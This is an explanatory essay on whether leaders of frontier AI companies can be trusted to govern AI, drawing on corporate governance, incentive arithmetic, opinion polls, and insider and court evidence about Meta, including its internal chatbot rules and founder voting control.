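# Can the leaders of technology companies be trusted to govern powerful AI? Corporate control and internal whistleblowers

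## Who controls the AI companies, and what trusting them would mean

Only a few companies, known as frontier AI companies, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known in the West are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by seven former OpenAI leaders; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk started and which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. At each, a handful of executives decide how to build, test and release systems that could affect people everywhere. Whether those executives deserve that power depends partly on their character, but also on company law, on what they stand to gain or lose, and on whether anyone outside would find out if they chose badly.

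### Who decides

The decisions at issue concern training (how large a model to build, and what to test before going further), release (who may use the model, and with which safeguards) and disclosure (what to tell the public and governments about capabilities, test results and accidents). Engineers and safety researchers give advice, but the chief executive and a few senior colleagues make the final decisions. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led OpenAI's GPT-3 project, but according to The Decoder he came to realise that people above him decided governance, safety studies and release strategy. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not feel its leaders were "taking these things seriously". Because Amodei runs a direct competitor of OpenAI, his judgement of its leaders is less reliable than his account of who made the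 decisions.

Most frontier companies also publish a safety framework, a policy that specifies which model capabilities require which safeguards. Each company writes its own framework and can amend it.

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss him or her, and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders own the company and elect the directors, normally with one vote per share, though some founders hold shares with extra votes. Directors have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act with care and loyalty for the company or the purpose it serves. In an ordinary company, that mostly means serving the shareholders' financial interest. In a public benefit corporation, a form that both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken, the directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each, which leaves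 directors a good deal of discretion.

OpenAI had a more unusual arrangement in 2023. Its board answered to no shareholders, and under the company's charter the directors owed their "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Fortune (2023) quoted the charter when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman that November.

Most of these controls exist to solve an agency problem, the risk that people who make decisions for others will serve themselves instead. Shareholders worry that managers will enrich themselves, so they elect directors to oversee the managers. An externality is a different problem, in which a decision harms people other than those who make it. A board can be perfectly loyal to its shareholders and still approve the launch of an AI system that endangers everyone else.

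### What "trust" can mean

People who say they trust or distrust an AI executive may have any of three things in mind. One is honesty, which means that the executive's public statements match what the executive knows. Comparing internal memos with press releases can test this.

Another is competence. A sincere leader can still misjudge a danger, which is easy to do with AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, notes that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist. The present leaders were also not selected for their judgement of such risks. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei himself spoke of "a certain randomness" in how a few people came to head these companies.

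The remaining sense of trust is confidence that incentives and constraints would make a leader act well, even one who is not exceptionally good or able, because the consequences of acting badly would be too severe or because somebody would prevent it. Most trust in large institutions is of this sort. Depositors leave their money in a bank without judging its chief executive's character, because regulators inspect the bank and can punish it. Unlike trust in one person's honesty, this kind of trust also survives a change of leader.

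Evidence that a leader can be trusted in one sense is weak evidence that they can be trusted in the others. A chief executive may tell the truth and understand the technology better than anyone, yet work in a company where no one can stop them from making a mistake.

### The argument for distrust

The case against leaving the decisions with company leaders has four premises:

1. Their decisions affect everyone.
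2. Their gains and losses differ from the public's.
3. No body inside the company can reliably overrule them.
4. Outsiders cannot see enough to correct them.

If all four hold, the public has only the leaders' honesty and skill to rely on. This conclusion does not assume that any of them has bad intentions. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors, made a similar argument in an *Economist* article summarised by Fortune (2024). They concluded that no AI company can be trusted to regulate itself.

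The most widely supported premise is that the decisions affect everyone. Bommasani and colleagues warn of severe and in some cases irreversible harms if powerful AI lacks proper safeguards, but add that experts disagree about how likely these are. The best reply is that the benefits are just as widespread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that declining to build it would deprive humanity of these cures or leave the technology to authoritarian states. If he is right, excessive caution also harms people who had no say in it, but this raises the stakes on both sides and hardly weakens the premise.

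The claim about gains and losses is more contested. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and points out that Amodei's worries led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. "Cannot" is too strong, because a company whose customers pay for reliability earns money by being careful, and Amodei's hope for a "race to the top" rests on that overlap. Leaders also have reputations to lose. But Amodei concedes in the same essay that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and leaders can have selfish motives other than money. Altman held no equity in OpenAI in 2023, yet he acknowledged getting "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, meaning an interesting life and influence.

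### The gap in incentives, with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how far the two sets of interests can diverge. A company worth $500bn can launch a model that will earn it $1bn, but the launch has a 0.1% chance of causing $10tn of harm.

Suppose a company worth $500bn would earn $1bn by launching an AI system that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10tn of damage. The public's expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is $10bn, ten times what the company would earn. The company cannot lose more than everything it has, so its own expected loss is 0.1% of $500bn, or $0.5bn. Managers who count only the company's money will launch, because the $1bn gain exceeds that loss. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it owns too little, compared with the damage it can do, for the threat of paying compensation to deter it.

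The same figures also give the highest risk that each side should accept. The company breaks even at a 0.2% chance of disaster ($1bn divided by $500bn). The public, if the company's $1bn is the only benefit, breaks even at 0.01% ($1bn divided by $10tn). If the risk is between those two numbers, managers can be honest, estimate it correctly, serve their shareholders faithfully, and still launch something the public should refuse. Paying the chief executive in shares does not help, because an executive with 2% of the company gains $20m from the launch against an expected loss of $10m, the same two-to-one ratio as the company.

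The result depends on the company's value. Above $1tn, the company's expected loss passes $1bn, and even a selfish company would do better not to launch. Real companies have approached or passed that value. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* put OpenAI at $852bn, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative blog hostile to Anthropic, put Anthropic at about $1.5tn at its stock market launch. Companies of that size have more to lose than the one in the example, but they also have more to gain from each launch, and neither valuation comes near $10tn.

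The example leaves out several reasons for caution. Some executives would refuse the bet on grounds of conscience, whatever it paid. A scandal can ruin a company's reputation long before it bankrupts the company, though only if the public can trace the harm to the decision. Executives can also be held personally liable for crimes, and the company's value doesn't limit a prison sentence. The example also leaves out competition, which favours taking the risk. If a rival is certain to impose the same risk next month, holding back costs the company $1bn and doesn't protect the public. Finally, the example ignores the benefit to users. A launch worth $20bn to people who pay little for it would be good for society even at these odds, but the company would count only its own $1bn of the benefit.

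### Who could stop them

OpenAI's experience offers evidence both for and against the premise that no internal body can reliably overrule a chief executive. Altman said in mid-2023 that the board could fire him. In November it did, and he was back within days. "The board did that," he remarked at Davos two months later, according to Fortune (2024). Defenders of the existing structures can fairly say that the directors had a real power and used it. But a dismissal that lasted less than a week is weak evidence that a board can reliably overrule a chief executive. It is also a single case, and other companies have built their boards differently.

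Shareholders might be a better check on management, but they would be protecting their own returns. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) reports that Altman gave this as a reason to keep OpenAI private, saying that stock market investors would look at some of its decisions about superintelligence "very strangely". By the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, both OpenAI and SpaceX were planning very large share offerings. Going public adds shareholders who can object to management's decisions, but many of them will object to lost revenue before they object to a risk to strangers.

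Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, with too little public information about training data sources, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects afterwards. They propose a "trust but verify" approach that relies on outside evaluators and legal protection for whistleblowers. Trade secrecy further limits what outsiders can learn. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal describes courts that refused criminal defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

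The strongest argument for trusting the leaders of AI companies is that they know the most about the technology. A regulator who understands less may make worse decisions, and make them more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislatures to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a full day to say hello. The leaders' knowledge is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to leave them unchecked, particularly when they decide how much of it to share.

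One objection to the whole argument is that whoever took over might be worse. A cautious company that stops may hand the lead to a reckless one, and governments have their own uses for powerful AI. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Washington Times (2026) reported that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The facts are in some dispute, since a CBS News interviewer told Amodei that the Pentagon said it had agreed to both restrictions in principle. By Anthropic's account, a private executive kept restrictions that elected officials wanted removed.

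The comparison is fair, because distrusting one decision-maker doesn't settle who should decide until someone names a better one. It counts against transferring all the decisions to a ministry or a rival, but much less against leaving them where they are and giving an outsider a veto. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to an industry that polices itself. He argues that bank supervision works because it is backed by serious government penalties, and that an evaluator whom a company invites in has no comparable backing.

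### What the executives say about their own power

Executives themselves have made some of the plainest arguments for distrust. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* reports that when Altman was asked in June 2023 whether the world should trust him, he answered, "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here." He added that he had no super-voting shares and that the board could fire him. His answer relied on these constraints, which were tested five months later when the board fired him.

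Amodei told CBS News in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. In January 2026 he published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted a passage where he says "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments is "actually AI companies themselves". In February 2026 he said that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". At the end of November 2026 he proposed principles for legislation that, in Hot Air's summary, would let government block both the release and the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

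Critics read such statements as salesmanship or strategy. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argues that Amodei favours the kind of regulation his company can afford, and Hot Air claims that the outside auditors he has in mind belong to his social and financial circle. Altman faced the same charge in 2023, called it intellectually dishonest, and said that small start-ups and open-source models below a very high capability threshold should escape most regulation. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and a leader gives up no power by saying he has too much. His words are therefore weak evidence until he accepts a limit he cannot later remove.

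### What the public thinks

Polls in 2026 found little public trust in the leaders of technology companies. Pew Research Center's *Key finding* (2026) reports that 33% of US adults expressed confidence in technology leaders in November, a smaller share than for any other group in the survey. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), released by the Washington AI Network, reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May. In that poll, 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" to make decisions about AI and 34% "not at all", while 54% trusted independent scientists at least to some degree. On regulation, 34% preferred the judgement of their member of Congress, 26% preferred that of an AI chief executive, and 40% were unsure. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% preferred the executive's judgement and 34% the member of Congress's. The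 network released the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of respondents trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

Younger people were even harsher about named individuals. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, and a majority distrusted each of the nine people listed. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, with Amodei at 75%. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 71% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman.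 Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not answer that they did not know him.

These polls don't separate views of leaders' honesty from views of their competence or the constraints on them, and a reputation can be unfair. Amodei scored worse than Altman despite his public warnings about AI. In an August post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), he called the hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to a general suspicion of companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades.

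### Insiders, and how to weigh what they disclose

Since outsiders see so little, much of what the public knows about these companies comes from people who worked in them. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a manager, regulator, legislator or journalist. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm an employer imposes because someone made a report. The law protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, depending on what they report and to whom.

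Two kinds of contract keep insiders quiet. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with publicly available facts. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect from competitors, which is the usual defence of non-disclosure agreements, but this does not justify a ban on criticism. In 2018, Christopher Wylie revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed. Katyal writes that he was one of the first technology whistleblowers, and one of the few, to risk liability for breaking one of these agreements.

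Four questions make disclosures from different companies comparable:

- What did the leaders know?
- What did they say?
- Who could overrule them?
- What happened to the insider?

We can learn about leaders' honesty by comparing what they knew with what they said, and about their competence from what they missed or misjudged. People who argue for distrust say that no one has the power to overrule these leaders. What happens to an insider who reports a problem also affects whether the next one will speak up.

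Insider evidence varies in quality. Documents written at the time deserve more weight than later recollections because nobody can rewrite an old email to suit a later dispute, although whoever leaks documents chooses which ones to leave out. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an interview because witnesses face questions from the other side and can be prosecuted for lying. Any report of testimony should also state the witness's interests, such as shares in the company, a job at a competitor, a lawsuit or a book.

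Over three weeks, the jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI saw emails, diary entries and text messages. Several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Both had sat on the board that lost its fight with Altman when he returned. Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI dismissed his claims as sour grapes. The jury found that he had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle which witnesses to believe.

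## Facebook and Meta: what insiders disclosed

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has the longest history of insiders testifying against a technology company's leadership. Between 2021 and 2025, five former employees told the US Senate that the company's leaders had misled the public or ignored evidence of harm, and in 2026 three juries found against Meta. Most of the evidence concerns social media, but Mark Zuckerberg, who has led the company since its founding and controls a majority of its shareholder votes, also decides how Meta builds and releases AI.

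### What the studies of teenagers measured

Frances Haugen, a product manager who joined Facebook in 2019, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and leaked documents to the press, as the privacy group EPIC recounts in *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). She had worked on misinformation and counter-espionage, so the research on teenagers that she disclosed was other people's work.

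The Wall Street Journal (2021) published the best-known line from these documents, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," which Facebook staff had written on a slide. The number came from a survey about "hard life moments" that researchers shared inside the company in November 2019. According to Digital Wellbeing, a website that reproduces the slides, the survey sampled 22,410 people in six countries, including the United States, Brazil and India.

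Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had recently had a problem such as loneliness or dissatisfaction with their body. The problem could have arisen anywhere, not just on Instagram. Anyone who answered yes at least once then got a follow-up survey asking whether Instagram had made one of their problems better, made it worse or had no impact.

The "one in three" therefore refers only to girls who had already reported a problem with body image. Facebook wrote, in notes it added to the slides before releasing them, that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the body-image question. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) reports that 22% of them said Instagram made them feel better about the problem and 45.5% said it had no impact, which leaves 32.5% who felt worse. Even in a properly random sample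 of 150, the margin of error on the gap between "worse" and "better" would be about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the 10.5-point gap here. The survey is therefore too small to establish that more girls with this problem felt worse than felt better.

Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, also objected that the survey recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram and could not show what Instagram caused. She was right, and for the same reason the survey cannot show that Instagram helps teenagers. Yet she then used it to defend the company, pointing out that on 11 of 12 issues more girls said Instagram had made things better than worse. On loneliness, 51% said better and 13% worse. Facebook's notes also describe the sample as non-random and unrepresentative.

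Another finding, that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, came from focus groups with only 40 teenagers, all of whom were already struggling. A separate survey covered 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed. That is consistent with the higher percentages, but even 1% would be a large number of people if it held across Instagram's users.

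Facebook surveyed a large sample, 50,590 people in ten countries, for a study of appearance-based comparison summarised by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. At the October 2021 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Senator Marsha Blackburn read out further internal figures. They showed that 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys on Instagram experienced negative social comparison, meaning that they felt worse after comparing themselves with others. These figures are self-reported, but they gave Facebook's leaders good reason to investigate further.

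Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, went much further than the researchers had, telling senators that the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer and would not do it "because they have put their immense profits before people". A survey of teenagers' feelings cannot support a claim about executives' motives, which requires a record of a decision in which safety and profit conflicted.

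### A decision about ranking

Some of Haugen's documents concern ranking, the software that chooses which posts each user sees first. In 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to posts that drew comments and reshares, and presented the change as a way to bring friends and families together. Staff later warned in internal memos that the change also rewarded outrage. One Polish political party told Facebook that it had responded by increasing the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80%, by its own estimate.

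Researchers proposed reducing the boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did so for posts about politics and health. In April 2020, after a meeting with Zuckerberg, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it significantly reduced the interactions that the 2018 system was meant to increase.

This is better evidence for Haugen's claim, because it concerns a specific choice by Zuckerberg, who had the final say. But it is still a colleague's summary of his reasons, and the partial change shows that he was willing to make some sacrifice. After Haugen's testimony, Zuckerberg replied that accusing Facebook of promoting anger for profit made no sense, since advertisers do not want their ads beside angry posts.

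### What executives told Congress

At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg answered a question about children and mental health by saying that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that Instagram's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". By then Facebook's researchers had been reporting teenagers' complaints about body image for more than a year, and according to The Wall Street Journal, a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited their findings.

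Neither statement directly contradicts the research. Many teenagers did report benefits, and nobody at Facebook had measured the size of Instagram's effect. But when Zuckerberg was asked about this very subject, he left out his own staff's negative findings. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at Haugen's hearing that he and Blackburn had specifically asked Facebook for such information and that the company had withheld it. Facebook gave Congress two of the research presentations on 29 September 2021, after the press had described them. The next day its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told senators that the research was "not a bombshell".

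The company's figures on hate speech were misleading in a similar way. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that AI, rather than people, did more than 95% of Facebook's hate speech removals. According to an internal estimate in Haugen's documents, Facebook acted on only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, including 38 found by software, then software accounts for 95% of the removals while 96% of the messages stay up. Someone who heard only Zuckerberg's figure would probably conclude that Facebook had the problem under control.

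### A survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned to Instagram as a consultant in 2019, thought Meta measured safety badly. The company published the "prevalence" of harmful content, meaning the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. That share is usually tiny, and it omits messages that hurt people without breaking a rule. Béjar wanted the company to ask users what had happened to them.

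Instagram's staff ran such a survey in 2021. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a newspaper report on Béjar, gives the results for users under 16. In the previous seven days, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, 26% had had a bad experience from seeing hostility over race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts. Instagram lowered its original figures to these after a reassessment. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, noted that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define an unwanted advance precisely. The 13% may therefore include anything from a clumsy compliment to an explicit demand.

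Béjar told the Senate in November 2023 that he had raised the problem with the company's leaders. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, he emailed Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer. The email included survey results and an account of sexual advances that his teenage daughter had received on Instagram. He said Zuckerberg never replied. The email shows what Béjar told them, but not why they did or did not act.

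Meta has since added separate accounts for teenagers, with tighter limits on messages and content, but Béjar remains critical. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he testified, as a witness for states suing Meta, that the company had consistently put profits before safety in designing its products.

### China, and an order not to speak

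Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, accused its leaders of deceiving Congress about China. In her memoir *Careless People* (March 2025) and in Senate testimony the next month, she said that Facebook had offered the Chinese government censorship tools and briefed Chinese officials on new technology, including AI. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg asking about "Project Aldrin", a three-year plan to enter China that Facebook allegedly drew up in 2014. *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China* (Ortutay, 2025) also reports her claim that the company built a large business there by helping China compete with the United States.

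Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reports that Meta called Wynn-Williams's claims false. Meta does not dispute that it once wanted to operate in China, a goal Zuckerberg had pursued openly, but the two sides disagree about how far the plans went. In written answers to senators in 2018, Facebook said that because China had blocked its service since 2009, it could not know exactly how the government would apply its laws there. If Facebook's staff had spent years discussing censorship and data storage with Chinese officials, as Wynn-Williams says, that answer was seriously misleading.

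Her account is strongest on what she saw before 2017. She also told senators that Meta's Llama models had helped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, but those models appeared years after she left, and anyone could download them. She had a book to sell and a grievance against her former employer. Meta says it fired her for poor performance, while she says it was retaliating for her complaint of sexual harassment.

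Meta responded through arbitration, a private process that replaces a court when a contract provides for it. Wynn-Williams had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. The day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop disparaging Meta. He was enforcing the contract and did not decide whether the book was true.

*Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company's Stunning Complicity with China* (2025), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, wrongly states that Meta forced courts to order the memoir off the shelves. The order did not bind the publisher, and shops went on selling the book. But it did stop the author from speaking freely about it, and any employee who had signed a similar agreement could see that they might be restricted in the same way if they published a book. Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg the day after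 the hearing and asked him to testify about the author's allegations.

### Research on children in virtual reality

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied users of virtual-reality headsets as Meta employees, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had responded to Haugen's leak by controlling research more tightly. Sattizahn said company lawyers screened and vetoed research on children's safety so that Meta would not have evidence of harm in its files. Savage said she could not tell senators what share of children were harmed in virtual reality because Meta would not let her study it.

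Sattizahn's most specific allegation concerned an interview between researchers and a family in Germany. A teenage boy told the researchers that adults in virtual reality had repeatedly propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superiors had the recording and written notes deleted.

Meta dismissed the claims as a false narrative built from selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this part of the business since 2022, including studies of young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That could explain why Meta deleted a particular recording, but not a refusal to study the question at all. The number of approved studies also does not show whether lawyers blocked the most important research.

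If Sattizahn and Savage are right, Haugen's disclosures had the perverse effect of discouraging the company from researching harm. Haugen could reveal what Facebook knew because its researchers had asked awkward questions and written down the answers. If a company stops doing such research, the next whistleblower has less to disclose, and its leaders can truthfully say that they know of no evidence of harm.

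### The rules for AI chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules on what its AI chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The chatbots could also write statements that demeaned people because of their race, and produce false information if they labelled it as false.

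Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman said the examples about children were mistakes that conflicted with company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls.

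Unlike the surveys of teenagers, this document needs almost no interpretation, because its rules applied directly to a product that children were using. The evidence does not show that Zuckerberg had read the passages. But "mistake" is a weak explanation, because several departments had reviewed the text and Meta changed it only when a reporter called.

### What courts found

Lawsuits forced Meta to produce more internal documents than any whistleblower had copied. State attorneys general began a joint investigation after the press reports of 2021, and 29 states sued in 2023. A separate case brought by New Mexico was the first to reach a verdict. The state's investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that in March 2026 jurors found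 that Meta had made false or misleading statements and unfairly exploited children's inexperience. They set a penalty of $375m. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567m for teenagers' mental health.

The next day, a Los Angeles jury reached its verdict in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), her lawyers showed the jury a Meta document with the line, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Instagram's minimum age is 13. Financial Express' *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids* reports that the jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing their apps and failed to warn of the dangers. Meta's share of the $6m award was $4.2m.

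The two juries answered different questions. New Mexico's jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled people and treated children unfairly, which did not require knowing how much Instagram contributes to depression in general. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff had to connect the apps to her own illness, and Meta's lawyers blamed her difficult home life. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The Los Angeles verdict is about one woman, so it does not make the 2019 survey proof that Instagram harms a third of girls. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

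The 29 states' case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026, but Meta settled before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1bn and denied wrongdoing, so the settlement establishes no facts about what he knew. Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'* notes that the agreement still needed a federal court's approval when the states announced it. Under the agreement, Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) adds that it must accept an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general. The auditor would partly address Haugen's 2021 complaint that no outsider could inspect Facebook's systems.

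The finding most relevant to the leaders' honesty came from a second New Mexico case, which grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal that Christopher Wylie helped expose in 2018. In September 2026 a jury considered 29 public statements by the company and its leaders on subjects such as privacy and hate speech, and found 26 of them misleading (bdnews24, *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico*, 2026). The court also found that Facebook had promised to tell users when an app misused their data and had deliberately failed to do so (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*, 2026). The judge ordered Meta to pay $25bn. Meta had argued that New Mexico failed to prove that any consumer was misled, and says it will appeal.

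None of these verdicts decided whether Wynn-Williams's claims about China are true or whether Meta suppressed research on virtual reality. Meta denies these allegations.

The penalties vary greatly in how much they could deter Meta, which had revenue of about $200bn and a profit of $60bn in 2025. The Los Angeles award was trivial by comparison, and Meta's shares closed slightly higher that day. The August settlement, spread over ten years, costs at most about $1.7bn a year, or less than 1% of annual revenue. The $25bn penalty would take more than 40% of a year's profit if it survives the appeal, but it came eight years after the scandal. Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn point out in *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win* that New Mexico went to trial after almost every other state had settled for far less.

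Legislators have done less than the courts. According to Financial Express, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on social media by March 2026, although at least 20 states passed laws on children and social media during 2025. NetChoice, a trade association that Meta and Google support, is asking courts to strike down the laws that require platforms to verify users' ages.

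## Founder voting control at Meta and xAI

Shareholders who lose confidence in a chief executive can normally elect directors who will replace him. They can't do so at Meta, or at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold special shares that carry ten votes each. This arrangement, called a dual-class share structure, lets a founder control a company while owning a minority of it.

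### How ten votes a share keep a founder in charge

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 14 of them. If every share has one vote, the founder has 14% of the votes. If the founder's shares have ten votes each and all the others have one, the founder has 140 votes against 86, or about 62%. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *b* of all the shares has this fraction of the votes:

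10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*) = 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*)

The founder has as many votes as all other shareholders combined when 10*b* = 1 − *b*, or *b* = 1/11. A founder who owns slightly more than one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, therefore wins every vote that needs a simple majority, even if all the other shareholders vote against him.

Zuckerberg's position is close to the one in the example. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, he controls 341.8 million ten-vote shares and 0.6 million ordinary ones. These make up about 13.5% of Meta's shares but carry 60.8% of the votes. He could sell nearly a third of his holding and still have half the votes, assuming the shares he sold lost their extra votes.

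### What Meta's other shareholders wanted

At Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives only combined vote totals, but Zuckerberg's holding is public, so anyone can subtract his votes. The blogger Mr. CorpGov did this in *Meta AGM Results*, assuming that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended.

| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
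|---|---|---|
| Hold a yearly vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on the risks of Meta's use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposals on pay, voting rights and published results. The proposals on AI and child safety would have failed even without his votes. Some outside shareholders may have opposed the particular remedy rather than its aim. In PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, supporters of the pay proposal claim that earlier child-safety proposals won up to 60% of the independent vote. Still, the 2026 results give little reason to expect that Meta's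 investors would make the company more careful with AI if they had the power.

All these proposals were requests, which a board may ignore even if they pass. In a company where each share has one vote, directors who ignored an 85% majority would risk losing their seats, but at Meta they need only Zuckerberg's support. John Elkann, a director who had attended fewer than 75% of the previous year's meetings, kept his seat with 82.7% of the vote, but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's shares.

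Meta's board replied that every director except Zuckerberg is independent under stock exchange rules, that only independent directors sit on its committees, and that they meet without managers present. These arrangements make it easier for directors to criticise Zuckerberg privately, but he can still replace any of them.

### The privacy lawsuit

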